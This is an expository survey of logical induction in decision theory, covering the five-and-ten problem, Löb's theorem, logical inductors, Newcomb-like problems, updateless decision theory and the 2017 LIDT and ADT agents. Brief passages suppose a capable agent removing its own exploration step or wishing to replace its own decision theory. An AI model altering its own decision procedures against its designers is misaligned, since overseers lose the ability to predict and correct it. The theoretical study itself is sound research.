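# Logical induction in decision theory: logical counterfactuals, updatelessness and embedded agency

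## The problem before 2017: agents that reason about their own choices

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. The usual method is to calculate how good the outcome of each available action would be on average if the agent took it, and then take the action with the best average. Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in 2016.

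Logical induction is relevant to decision theory when an agent has to reason about itself. The source code of a deterministic program fixes its output, so what the program will do is a mathematical fact. While the program is still deliberating, both it and anyone trying to predict it are uncertain about that fact. Researchers at and around MIRI have tried to build a decision theory on logical inductors, but the difficulties they hoped to overcome predate logical induction. The simplest to state involves a choice between two banknotes.

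### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Obviously it should take the $10. The problem goes back to a 2013 technical note by Benya Fallenstein of MIRI. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what goes wrong when an agent is part of the environment it acts on, give a version in which the agent A and its universe U are both short programs:

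```
A():
    search for proofs, up to some limit, of sentences of the form
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
        with x and y each equal to 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent and the universe are both programs, and each can refer to its own source code and the other's through a standard programming trick called quining. The agent receives whichever amount it picks. It searches for a proof that the $5 is the better choice, taking the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Since the $5 is not the better choice, one expects the agent to find no such proof.

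In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. As *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) states it, if Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) proves □P → P, then it proves P. Here □P means "P has a proof", so the implication amounts to "if I can prove P, then P is true". The system can therefore prove this implication only for sentences P that it can prove anyway, although one might expect a sound system to prove it for every P.

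Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof within reach of the agent's search.
2. The agent then finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0. Since 5 is more than 0, it returns 5.
3. The universe returns what the agent returns, so U() = 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. "A() = 10" is now false. In ordinary logic "if F then G" is true whenever F is false, so the second half of P is true too.
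5. Hence if P has a proof, P is true. In symbols, □P → P.
6. Steps 1 to 5 rest on nothing except the two programs and elementary logic, so the agent's own proof system can go through them. It proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, it proves P.
8. The agent, if it searches for long enough, finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. It takes the $5, so the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is vacuously true because its premise is false. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the longer search is what finds the proof. There is a gap between steps 6 and 8, since Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length and the agent's search is limited. Levine describes how Andrew Critch used a bounded form of the theorem for a similar program, which cooperates with a copy of itself once its search limit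 is high enough. Finding an explicit limit that is high enough for that program is still an open problem.

The same problem can arise in an agent that does not treat the $10 as a default and the $5 as the thing to prove. Suppose an agent looks for any proof about what its actions lead to, shortest proofs first, and takes whichever action comes out better. In the simple universe above it takes the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they hardly lengthen as the universe becomes harder to predict. In a more complicated universe that behaves identically, the spurious proof becomes the shortest.

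A more natural reply, that no real machine is certain of its own behaviour, if only because hardware fails, helps less than it seems to. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the same argument on the assumption that it does. The wrong kind of uncertainty also leads to bad predictions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It concludes that going right would mean it was insane, with all the other consequences of insanity, so it goes left. Although its probabilities are all well defined, it has learned nothing about what lies to the right.

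The agent lacks a sound way to handle logical counterfactuals. These are claims about what would follow if a false logical statement were true, such as the statement that a program gives an output it does not give. If every if-then statement with an impossible condition counts as true, then "if A took the $10, it would get $10" and "if A took the $10, it would get nothing" are both true, so the agent cannot use them to rank its actions.

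People handle these suppositions easily. Someone about to take the $10 may predict something bizarre when they imagine taking the $5, such as that they would have to be blind, but this does no harm because it counts against the worse option. The program is stuck because its absurd prediction is about the $10, which it ought to take. The example matters to Demski and Garrabrant because it removes every other difficulty and a correct account of "what would happen if I did this" is still missing. They do not expect future machines to fail at this particular choice.

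### Logical uncertainty and logical inductors

Ordinary probabilities don't solve this problem. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) divided by P(A). If A is the action of taking the $10 and the agent knows that it won't take it, then P(A) is 0, and the expected value of taking the $10 is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth probability 1, and the output of a program whose code is known is a logical truth, so an agent that has its own code is already certain which action it will take.

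*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 to illustrate the problem. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and by the laws of probability a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who has not done the calculation is uncertain about the digit. This is logical uncertainty, which means uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet computed or proved. One reduces it by thinking, not by observing the world as one would to find out how a coin landed.

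Their proposal treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices. Each logical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and a price of 50 cents on day n, written ℙₙ(φ) = 0.5, stands for a probability of 50%. Two more ingredients complete the picture:

- The deductive process is a growing list of proved sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on, that the reasoner sees day by day. For example, Dₙ might hold every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
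- A trader is a betting strategy. Each day it issues orders to buy and sell shares at the current prices, and the size of each order must vary continuously with the prices. An efficiently computable trader works out its orders for day n in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

To measure a trader's success one needs a value for shares in sentences that nobody has yet settled. Let W be any assignment of true and false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in Dₙ true. Let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the worth of all the trader's cash and shares after day n if W is how things are. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

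{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W consistent with Dₙ }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In words, the trader risks a limited amount and stands to gain without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets it.

A market that sells shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever is not a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day. Until the sentence appears in the deductive process, the trader may be down 50 cents a share. From that day on, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader can no longer lose money and the profit grows by 50 cents a day.

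Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm merges more and more traders into one large trader, then sets each day's prices so that this trader gains almost nothing. Such prices exist because the trader's orders change continuously with the prices, so if it buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between.

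Many properties follow from this single criterion. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however far off its proof may be. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor's prices come to reflect this for each new input long before anyone could run the program on it. When there is no pattern to find, the prices settle at the right frequency. For example, take the statements "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack grows so fast that these digits are far out of reach. If no efficient method predicts the digits, the price of the nth statement on day n tends to 10%, and moves to 0 or 1 only much later, when the digit is known. These properties are useful to an agent that needs beliefs about other programs. Levine suggests using the price of "my opponent cooperates" in place of a proof that has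 not yet been found.

Beliefs about oneself matter more here. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter paper by the same group, describes two properties of this kind. One is that a logical inductor has accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. If its price for a sentence lies clearly between a and b on day n, then on the same day it assigns a probability near 1 to the statement that the price is in that range. This could easily have led to paradox with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A low price makes the sentence true, and a high price makes it false. A logical inductor's price for such sentences converges to 50 cents, close enough to the threshold that no trader restricted to continuous strategies can profit.

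The other property is that the inductor trusts its later beliefs. Today's price for a sentence is approximately today's expectation of its price on a given later day. A stronger form of trust also holds. Conditional on the inductor's later probability for φ being above p, its present probability for φ is at least about p. This condition has to be slightly blurred, because an inductor that knew a later price exactly could predict paradoxical sentences like the one above better than its later self. A proof system cannot have the corresponding trust in its own proofs because of Löb's theorem, which also caused the agent with the banknotes to fail.

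For decision theory the gaps count as much as the theorems. A logical inductor makes no decisions, not even about which sentences deserve its computing time. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". They are also frank about impossible suppositions. In 1993 a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false would have talked about non-modular elliptic curves. After the proof of 1994, logic alone gives the answer "everything". While a proof is still far off, an inductor's prices have to leave room for the theorem to be false, and its beliefs about that case are probably sensible. But the price of a refuted sentence goes to 0, and nothing in the criterion ensures that the probabilities conditional on it are reasonable. A deterministic agent that compares three actions asks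 about at least two such impossible cases every time it chooses. (The five-and-ten problem did come back, in a changed form, for the first agent built on an inductor.)

### Predictors and updateless decisions

Further puzzles arise when something else in the environment can predict what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a reliable predictor has set out two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

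Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they bring about, recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 whatever the other contains. Evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the news of taking them would be, recommends taking only one. By this measure, if the predictor is right with probability q, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − q). Taking one box is therefore worth more when q is above 50.05%.

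The dispute raises the problem of logical counterfactuals again. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which you can see the million in its box. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI proposed, still recommends leaving the $1,000, because it compares what the box would hold under different assumptions about what the theory recommends. But the theory's recommendation is a fixed mathematical fact. Schwarz points out that one would have to say how to compute probabilities on the supposition that it was different, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this means supposing something impossible.

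Counterfactual mugging is a harder problem. Nesov (2009) posed it in *Counterfactual Mugging* with stakes of $100 and $10,000. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses smaller stakes. In that version, Omega, a perfect and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays you $100, provided that you would have handed over the $10 if it had landed heads. The coin has landed heads, and you must decide whether to pay.

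Paying now is a pure loss, and both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Nearly everyone agrees that you should commit to paying before the toss if you can. People disagree about whether you should pay if you never had that chance and already know the coin didn't land tails.

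A reader's reply beneath Nesov's post shows how much the answer depends on what one expected beforehand. Imagine a second being, No-mega, that pays the large prize only to people who would have refused Omega. If you meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, then at the stakes above a policy of paying is worth $45 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $100 × p. Paying is better only when p is below 9/29, or about 31%. This does not refute the case for paying, since the original story includes only Omega, but it shows that "what I would have wanted beforehand" is undefined until someone specifies which earlier point is meant and what probabilities applied then.

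An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) picks the response that looks best from its prior, meaning the probabilities it had before its present observation. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) describes the agent as a program S that knows its own source code, and the world as a program, or a list of possible programs, that calls S. When S receives an input, it considers how those programs would run if it returned each possible output for that input, and returns the output with the best overall result. It does not rule out programs that conflict with what it has observed.

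In the notation of Demski and colleagues, π* is the agent's actual policy, o an observation, A(o) the set of actions open to it on seeing o, u its utility, and E an expectation taken with the prior. The first version of the theory, now called UDT 1.0, is

π*(o) = the action a in A(o) that maximises E[ u | π*(o) = a ].

In the mugging, o is "Omega asks for $10". Paying scores $45, refusing scores 0, and the agent pays.

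UDT 1.0 optimises each response separately, which can lead it to a worse outcome. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. Green both times earns $10, red both times earns $5, and a mixture earns nothing. Let g be the prior probability that the agent presses green in the other round. Pressing green now is worth $10 × g and pressing red is worth $5 × (1 − g), so an agent whose g is below one third presses red. It presses red in the other round for the same reason, and earns $5 instead of $10. This failure requires the two rounds to look different. If they looked identical, UDT 1.0 would choose a single response for both rounds and press green.

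Dai had assumed that the best overall strategy would "somehow fall out of" choosing each output well, in a passage that *UDT1.01*, a later series of posts on the subject, quotes. A counterexample of this sort led to UDT 1.1 in 2010, which optimises the whole policy at once:

π* = the policy π that maximises E[ u | π* = π ].

The agent with the buttons now compares four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and chooses the one worth $10. But the search grows quickly with the number of observations. With two possible responses to each of thirty observations, there are more than a billion policies. Demski and colleagues think it unrealistic for a powerful agent to settle all its responses in one computation before it has seen anything.

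Both versions lean on a component that nobody had built. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of giving output Y to input X under UDT 1.0 as

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible execution histories E of the world programs, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of that history if the algorithm were to return Y on X. For UDT 1.1, M takes a complete table of responses in place of the pair X and Y. Dai called M a "mathematical intuition" and left it as a placeholder, because handling logical uncertainty was an open problem in 2009. Seven years later a logical inductor was a natural candidate for the job. But M has to supply probabilities for every output that the algorithm might return, including all those that it in fact does not, and on such suppositions the logical induction criterion gives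 no guarantee.

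## The first logical-inductor agent and its two failures, 2017

The simplest way to build an agent on a logical inductor is to read the value of each action off the inductor's prices. Logical inductor decision theory (LIDT) does this. It describes a sequence of agents A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, each with a decision of its own to make. Agent Aₙ runs the inductor up to day n and then follows the rule

Aₙ = the action a that maximises 𝔼ₙ[ Uₙ | Aₙ = a ].

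Here Uₙ is the utility that results from the decision, and 𝔼ₙ is an expectation calculated from the prices on day n. If Uₙ can take only finitely many values u, the conditional expectation is

𝔼ₙ[ Uₙ | Aₙ = a ] = Σ u × ℙₙ(Uₙ = u and Aₙ = a) / ℙₙ(Aₙ = a).

This is evidential decision theory, except that the agent's uncertainty about its own action is logical uncertainty about the output of a program. Each agent cares only about its own Uₙ. The inductor connects the agents, because the deductive process eventually proves what each agent did and what utility it received, and prices on later days reflect those results.

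Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, described two ways a logical-inductor agent goes wrong. It can hold a false belief about an action forever because it never takes that action, and it cannot set aside what it has learned by computing. Garrabrant thought both problems were general enough to also occur outside logical induction.

### Bets that never settle

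Garrabrant's version of the five-and-ten problem sets Uₙ = Aₙ/10, so taking the 5 is worth 0.5 and taking the 10 is worth 1. The agent takes the 5 if the expected utility conditional on taking it is strictly higher than that conditional on taking the 10, and otherwise takes the 10. There is a logical inductor with which the agent ends up taking the 5 every time, even though inductors learn from experience.

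The algorithm that produces logical inductors gives each trader some starting wealth, and the construction exploits the fact that the logical induction criterion doesn't settle how much. Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth and spends it on conditional bets, which count only if their condition comes true. To bet at odds p that taking the 10 won't pay 1, for instance, a trader sells one share of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" and buys p shares of "Aₙ = 10". If p is the market's current conditional probability, the sale exactly pays for the purchase. If the agent then takes the 5, both kinds of share are worthless and the trader breaks even.

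1. The wealthy trader bets until 𝔼ₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = 5] is about 0.5 and 𝔼ₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = 10] is about 0. No other trader has enough money to move these values much.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the 5.
3. The deductive process adds the facts that Aₙ = 5 and Uₙ = 0.5. The trader's bets about the 5 were accurate, and its bets about the 10 are void.
4. The trader has lost nothing, so it does the same thing the next day.

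A rival could correctly bet that the 10 pays well, but those bets would also be void, so the rival can't make money and the prices still satisfy the criterion. (The trader needs each day's result before it bets again, so if the deductive process is slower than that, the trader has to bet on days spaced further apart.) As with the spurious proof, a false belief leads the agent to avoid the 10, which keeps the belief from being corrected.

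In the comments on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat pointed out that this particular case has a fix. An ordinary inductor's prices satisfy the laws of probability only in the limit. The fix is to require prices to be consistent with "and", "or" and "not" every day, and to give every sentence already proved a price of 1. "If Aₙ = 10 then Uₙ = 1" follows immediately from the definition of Uₙ, so its price is 1. The price of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" must then equal the price of "Aₙ = 10". As long as that price isn't 0, the expectation of Uₙ conditional on Aₙ = 10 is 1, however wealthy the trader is.

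Eisenstat did not think this solved the problem, which the banknotes only illustrate. The reason for using an inductor is to handle decisions where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience. Without a proof to fix the conditional price, a trader can again push it to any value.

Knowing the payoff rules isn't always enough either. Gary Drescher had earlier described an agent that can take $5 for certain or choose a risky action that pays $10 if a sentence G is false and nothing if G is true. G is true exactly when the agent's probability for G is below 0.1, and that probability is 0.1. The risky action is therefore worth $9. But if the agent is practically certain that it will take the $5, its probability for G conditional on the risky action can be above one half without any incoherence that Drescher could find. The risky action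 then looks worth less than $5, so the agent takes the $5, as it expected. Drescher tentatively took the example as a sign that agents' beliefs must meet some requirement beyond coherence.

Another reader, William_S, suggested adding new traders before each decision to keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't make the wealthy trader lose any money, because its bets take effect only if the agent actually takes the 10, whatever probability the market assigns to that. He conceded that an all-powerful hostile trader is a worst case. Researchers resort to worst cases because the detailed behaviour of logical inductors is so hard to analyse. He expected the problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, though he called that a difficult question.

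This has some support from outside logical induction. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) compares the "enforcing trader" to a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter about AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment. If AIXI's prior gives enough weight to a world that punishes any departure from a certain sequence of actions, AIXI follows that sequence and never discovers that the punishment isn't real.

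### Exploration

The obvious remedy is to make the agent try everything occasionally. Garrabrant's modified agent picks a small number ε and goes down this list, stopping at the first line that applies:

- if ℙₙ(Aₙ = 5) < ε, take the 5
- if ℙₙ(Aₙ = 10) < ε, take the 10
- if 𝔼ₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = 5] > 𝔼ₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = 10], take the 5
- otherwise, take the 10.

The agent explores by taking any action to which the market assigns too low a probability. An agent that searches for proofs can follow a similar rule, called the chicken rule, and take any action it has proved it won't take.

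The agent needs no dice for this. Suppose the wealthy trader has made the 5 look better. "Aₙ = 10" is then true exactly when its own price is below ε, just like the paradoxical sentences that logical inductors price at their thresholds. Its price settles close to ε, and the agent takes the 10 on about that fraction of days, with no efficient way for a trader to tell which. On those days the bets against the 10 come due and the wealthy trader pays. It eventually runs out of money, the estimate for the 10 recovers, and the agent takes the 10 on all but a fraction ε of days. (Strictly, Garrabrant's claim is about lower density, meaning that the running share of days on which the agent takes the 5 keeps returning to ε or less.)

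Exploration solves the five-and-ten problem, but it is dangerous for an agent that makes many decisions, because some actions are too harmful to take even once. *Musings on Exploration* mentions launching a nuclear arsenal and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. LIDT cannot represent this danger properly, because it scores each decision separately and nothing an agent does on one day can harm its results on the next.

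A reply to the post points out that an agent learns mostly from the exploration of simpler agents earlier in the sequence, so any one agent might explore very little itself. But exploration still never stops along the sequence as a whole. The data are also poor because small errors are magnified when an action is rare. If the agent takes an action 1% of the time, an error of 0.001 in the numerator of a probability conditional on that action becomes an error of 0.1 in the result.

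*Musings on Exploration* predicts that a capable agent would remove its own exploration step. A commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent that could see how much its reasoning depends on exploration would have a reason to keep the step.

### When something predicts the agent

The more serious problem with exploration is that the agent can take the same action for two different reasons. It may take the 5 because the 5 looks best or because the exploration rule requires it. If something in the environment responds to a prediction of the agent's action, taking the 5 for one reason can have quite different consequences from taking it for the other.

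Garrabrant shows this with a game close to Newcomb's problem. The agent gets what it takes, plus 100 times the probability that its own inductor gives to its taking the 5:

payoff = Aₙ + 100 × ℙₙ(Aₙ = 5).

(Garrabrant divides this by 1,000 to keep the utility between 0 and 1.) An agent that always took the 5, and whose inductor expected it to, would get 5 + 100 = 105, while an agent that always takes the 10 gets 10. The figures below illustrate what a LIDT agent with ε = 0.01 finds when it tries each action.

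| Predicted probability of taking the 5 | Payoff for taking the 5 | Payoff for taking the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 55 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

The 10 is better by 5 in every row. An agent that starts in the top row occasionally explores the 10, gets 109 instead of 104, and learns to take the 10 more often. As it does, ℙₙ(Aₙ = 5) falls, and the agent moves down the table until it gets about 11. It would be far better off in the top row, but exploration only lets it compare the two payoffs within a row, because the agent can look up ℙₙ(Aₙ = 5) before it acts and that number stays the same whichever action it then takes. *Predictable Exploration* (2017) describes the general problem, which is that the agent learns what happens if it takes an action unpredictably but needs to know what happens if it takes the action predictably.

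The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Say each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player then does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A LIDT agent plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to predict its move and copy it. Suppose they begin by cooperating. The opponent can't foresee the agent's exploratory defections, so the agent gets 3 when it explores and learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects as well. Both end up with 1, and the agent continues to treat the opponent's move as independent of its own.

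*Predictable Exploration* describes two problems with exploring on a schedule that others can predict. If the inductor can predict the schedule too, the agent knows what it is about to do, and its estimates for the other actions are unreliable again. And in the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent that can predict a cooperative move may exploit it.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Garrabrant's game, the predictor knows exactly as much as the agent. Drescher had proposed a related problem, Agent Simulates Predictor, in April 2010, distilling it from prisoner's dilemma cases that Wei Dai and others had discussed. In this problem, the agent plays Newcomb's problem against a predictor with less computing power, so the agent can work out what the predictor did. The predictor still predicts well, and the agent does worse than a less powerful agent would.

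*Agents That Can Predict Their Newcomb Predictor* (2015) works through a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor and the agent both search for proofs. The predictor, Omega, searches for a proof of what the agent will do, using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, up to some maximum proof length. It fills the large box only if it proves that the agent will take that box alone. The agent uses Peano arithmetic, a weaker system, but has no limit on its search. It looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then for one that yields $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

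Omega's search is finite, so the agent can retrace it and prove what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both yields $1,000. In either case, it takes both. ZFC proves that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, so Omega can prove all of this in few steps. Omega therefore leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

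If the agent has the stronger axioms and the limited search while Omega has the weaker axioms and no limit, the agent takes one box and gets $1 million, because it can prove that Omega fills the box exactly when the agent takes only that box. One commenter suggested that the first agent may have been right to take both boxes, since it can't prove from its own axioms that Omega's are consistent. He still found it worrying that this agent proves that taking one box would yield nothing, and doesn't prove that it would yield $1 million.

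With logical inductors, strength of axioms matters less, because an inductor with enough computing time learns to trust the results of stronger systems. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) therefore restates the problem in terms of time alone. The agent runs its inductor to day n, and the predictor runs one only to an earlier day g(n). The predictor might put money in the box in proportion to the probability it gives to one-boxing. If the agent settles into a habit, the predictor will eventually predict its choice correctly every time. But if g(n) is small enough, the agent can calculate the predictor's exact probability before choosing. It then knows how much is in the box, and because taking both boxes adds $1,000 to that amount, a LIDT agent takes both. The predictor learns to expect this and leaves the box nearly empty.

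Some people don't regard this as a mistake. They say a predictor that the agent can simulate completely might as well be a rock, since nothing the agent now does can alter it. Drescher accepted that the predictor doesn't depend on the decision in the sense used by updateless decision theory as then formulated. But he thought the question was whether that is the right sense of "depend" for making decisions, and citing the theory's own definition can't settle that. The agents that ignore the connection do reliably end up with less money.

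### The hidden bit

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee exploration. It is a form of counterfactual mugging. The predictor is now much more powerful than the agent, but there is one bit, bₙ, that the agent knows and the predictor does not. The bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Formally, it is the truth value of a sentence that Peano arithmetic doesn't settle. The agent's deductive process includes bₙ by day n, whereas the predictor's inductor, ℚₙ, receives it only much later. Garrabrant also grants the predictor perfect knowledge of what the agent would do if someone fed it a false value of the bit. Leaving out the division by 1,000 again, the payoff is

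Aₙ + bₙ × 100 × ℚₙ(Aₙ = 5 | bₙ = 0).

If the bit is 0, the agent gets what it takes. If the bit is 1, it also gets up to 100, depending on the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken the 5 if the bit had been 0. Suppose the predictor is always right.

| Policy | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take the 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
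| Take the 5 if b = 0, the 10 if b = 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Take the 10 if b = 0, the 5 if b = 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

An agent that didn't yet know the bit would easily see the appeal of taking the 5. This predictor can tell when the agent is about to explore, so exploring the 5 would also bring the reward, and taking the 5 would average 55, compared with 10.

But the agent knows the bit. If the bit is 0, the prediction has no effect on the payoff, and 10 is more than 5. If it is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done with a 0, which its present choice doesn't affect, so 10 is still better than 5. The agent therefore almost always takes the 10 and averages about 10, when it could have averaged 57.5.

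Garrabrant admits that the problem looks contrived but says such situations come up all the time. Someone with no secret may still refuse to answer certain questions, even though refusing does them some social harm, because refusing only when they had something to hide would give the secret away. Poker players constantly face the same issue, because what opponents can infer from how they play one hand depends on how they would have played another.

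Before it learns the bit, the agent would also prefer to replace its decision theory with another one. It can predict that it will take the 10 either way and average 10, but it would rather bind itself to take the 5 on seeing a 0. With these illustrative figures, it should be willing to give up as much as 47.5 to be able to do so. Garrabrant regards such a preference as a bad sign for any decision theory, especially for anyone hoping to understand what an agent built on it will eventually do.

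### No prior to go back to

An ordinary Bayesian agent could get the 57.5 by using updateless decision theory to choose the row of the table that is best according to its prior. This works because a Bayesian's present beliefs are its prior conditioned on what it has observed. The prior already covers what every policy would lead to under every possible observation, so the agent can remove an observation without losing anything else it knows.

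A logical inductor's beliefs can't be separated in this way. Its prices on day n result from n days of trading, in which some traders have grown rich, others have gone broke, and new ones have carried out longer calculations. An agent can go back to the prices from an early day, before the inductor knew the bit, but those prices also predate most of what the inductor learned about predictors, payoffs and the agent's own behaviour. When asked whether an agent could look for muggings at the start and decide then how to respond, Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough even to recognise them.

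Garrabrant had already tried to supply the missing prior. In 2016 he introduced universal inductors, which assign probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s. A universal inductor starts with no theorems, and its prices form a proper probability distribution every day. If each position in the string stands for a logical sentence, conditioning a universal inductor on the theorems of Peano arithmetic gives a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic, and conditioning it on the theorems of ZFC gives one for ZFC. This seemed to provide a single prior from which an agent could choose a policy before it had seen any mathematics.

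*A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* describes an agent in which one part produces logical facts and another uses a universal inductor to choose a policy, which is a function from those facts to an action. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it, then applies that policy to the facts.

A universal inductor is uncertain about which theory it is in, but updatelessness about computations requires uncertainty about what computations output. Suppose a counterfactual mugging depends on a distant digit of π. A short program can print the digits of π, but a program that prints a string matching π for a very long way and then differing must be much longer. The inductor favours strings with short programs, so once it is powerful enough, it can predict the later digits from the start of the string alone, without being told that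 it is dealing with Peano arithmetic.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent's prior assigns 99.9% probability to the digit being one for which Omega asks for $10, and 0.1% to it being one for which Omega pays $100. A policy of paying is then worth 0.999 × (−$10) + 0.001 × $100 = −$9.89, so the agent refuses. It has ignored every theorem it was supposed to ignore, but its prior already contained the information about the digit.

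## Two attempted repairs: asymptotic decision theory and policy selection, 2017 to 2018

LIDT goes wrong because it learns about an action only by taking it, and because it can't set aside what it has computed. Asymptotic decision theory (ADT), which dates from late 2016, addresses the first problem. The version described here is from September 2018. Policy selection, which Demski published in December 2017, addresses the second problem.

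### Substituting agents into the environment

Someone looking at a decision problem from outside can ask how different agents would do in it. ADT lets the agent ask the same question. An embedder is a candidate model of the environment as a function into which different agents can be substituted, and Eₙ(a) is the utility that agent a would get on day n if embedder E were right. ADT has a finite list of embedders and a finite list of simpler agents it can imitate, such as "always take the 5". Its inductor sees each day's utility the day after. On day n, ADT goes through four steps:

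1. For each embedder E, it finds the listed agent a with the highest 𝔼ₙ[Eₙ(a)]. Call this agent best(E).
2. It drops every embedder that conflicts with reality. E survives only if substituting ADT itself into E gives roughly the utility that ADT actually expects, so that |𝔼ₙ[Eₙ(ADT)] − 𝔼ₙ[Uₙ]| < δₙ, where δₙ is a tolerance that shrinks towards 0.
3. Among the survivors, it picks the most optimistic embedder, the one with the highest 𝔼ₙ[Eₙ(best(E))].
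4. It does what best(E) does.

Suppose the agent faces the two banknotes with three embedders on its list.

| Embedder | Payoff for taking the 5 | Payoff for taking the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 10 |
| Too pessimistic | 5 | 0 |
| Too optimistic | 20 | 0 |

The third embedder predicts the highest payoff, 20 for taking the 5, so the agent takes the 5. It gets only 5, and the third embedder fails the filter. The other two embedders both predicted the payoff for the 5 correctly, but the accurate one predicts 10 for taking the 10, so the agent now takes the 10. The result rules out the pessimistic embedder, which represents the belief that could trap a LIDT agent forever.

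ADT needs no exploration to do this. When LIDT takes the 5, any bet on what it would get for the 10 is void. ADT instead uses embedders, which are functions that can be evaluated for either note whatever the agent did. Bets on an embedder's values are therefore settled, so a wealthy trader can't keep their prices too low.

ADT can also one-box in Agent Simulates Predictor. Suppose the agent gets $1,000,000 times the probability its own inductor assigns to it taking one box, plus $1,000 if it takes both. An embedder for this game can substitute another agent both as the one who chooses and as the one whose choice the inductor predicts. "Always take one box" then earns $1,000,000 and "always take both" earns $1,000. If ADT learns to use this embedder, it copies the agent that always takes one box.

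It still refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, because paying looks like a pure loss once the inductor knows how the coin landed. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) proposed average decision theory, which does pay, because it follows whichever strategy does best on average over a sequence of problems, such as muggings that depend on successive digits of π. But its answer changes if the same mugging is put in a different sequence, such as one containing only the even digits, and nothing determines which sequence is right.

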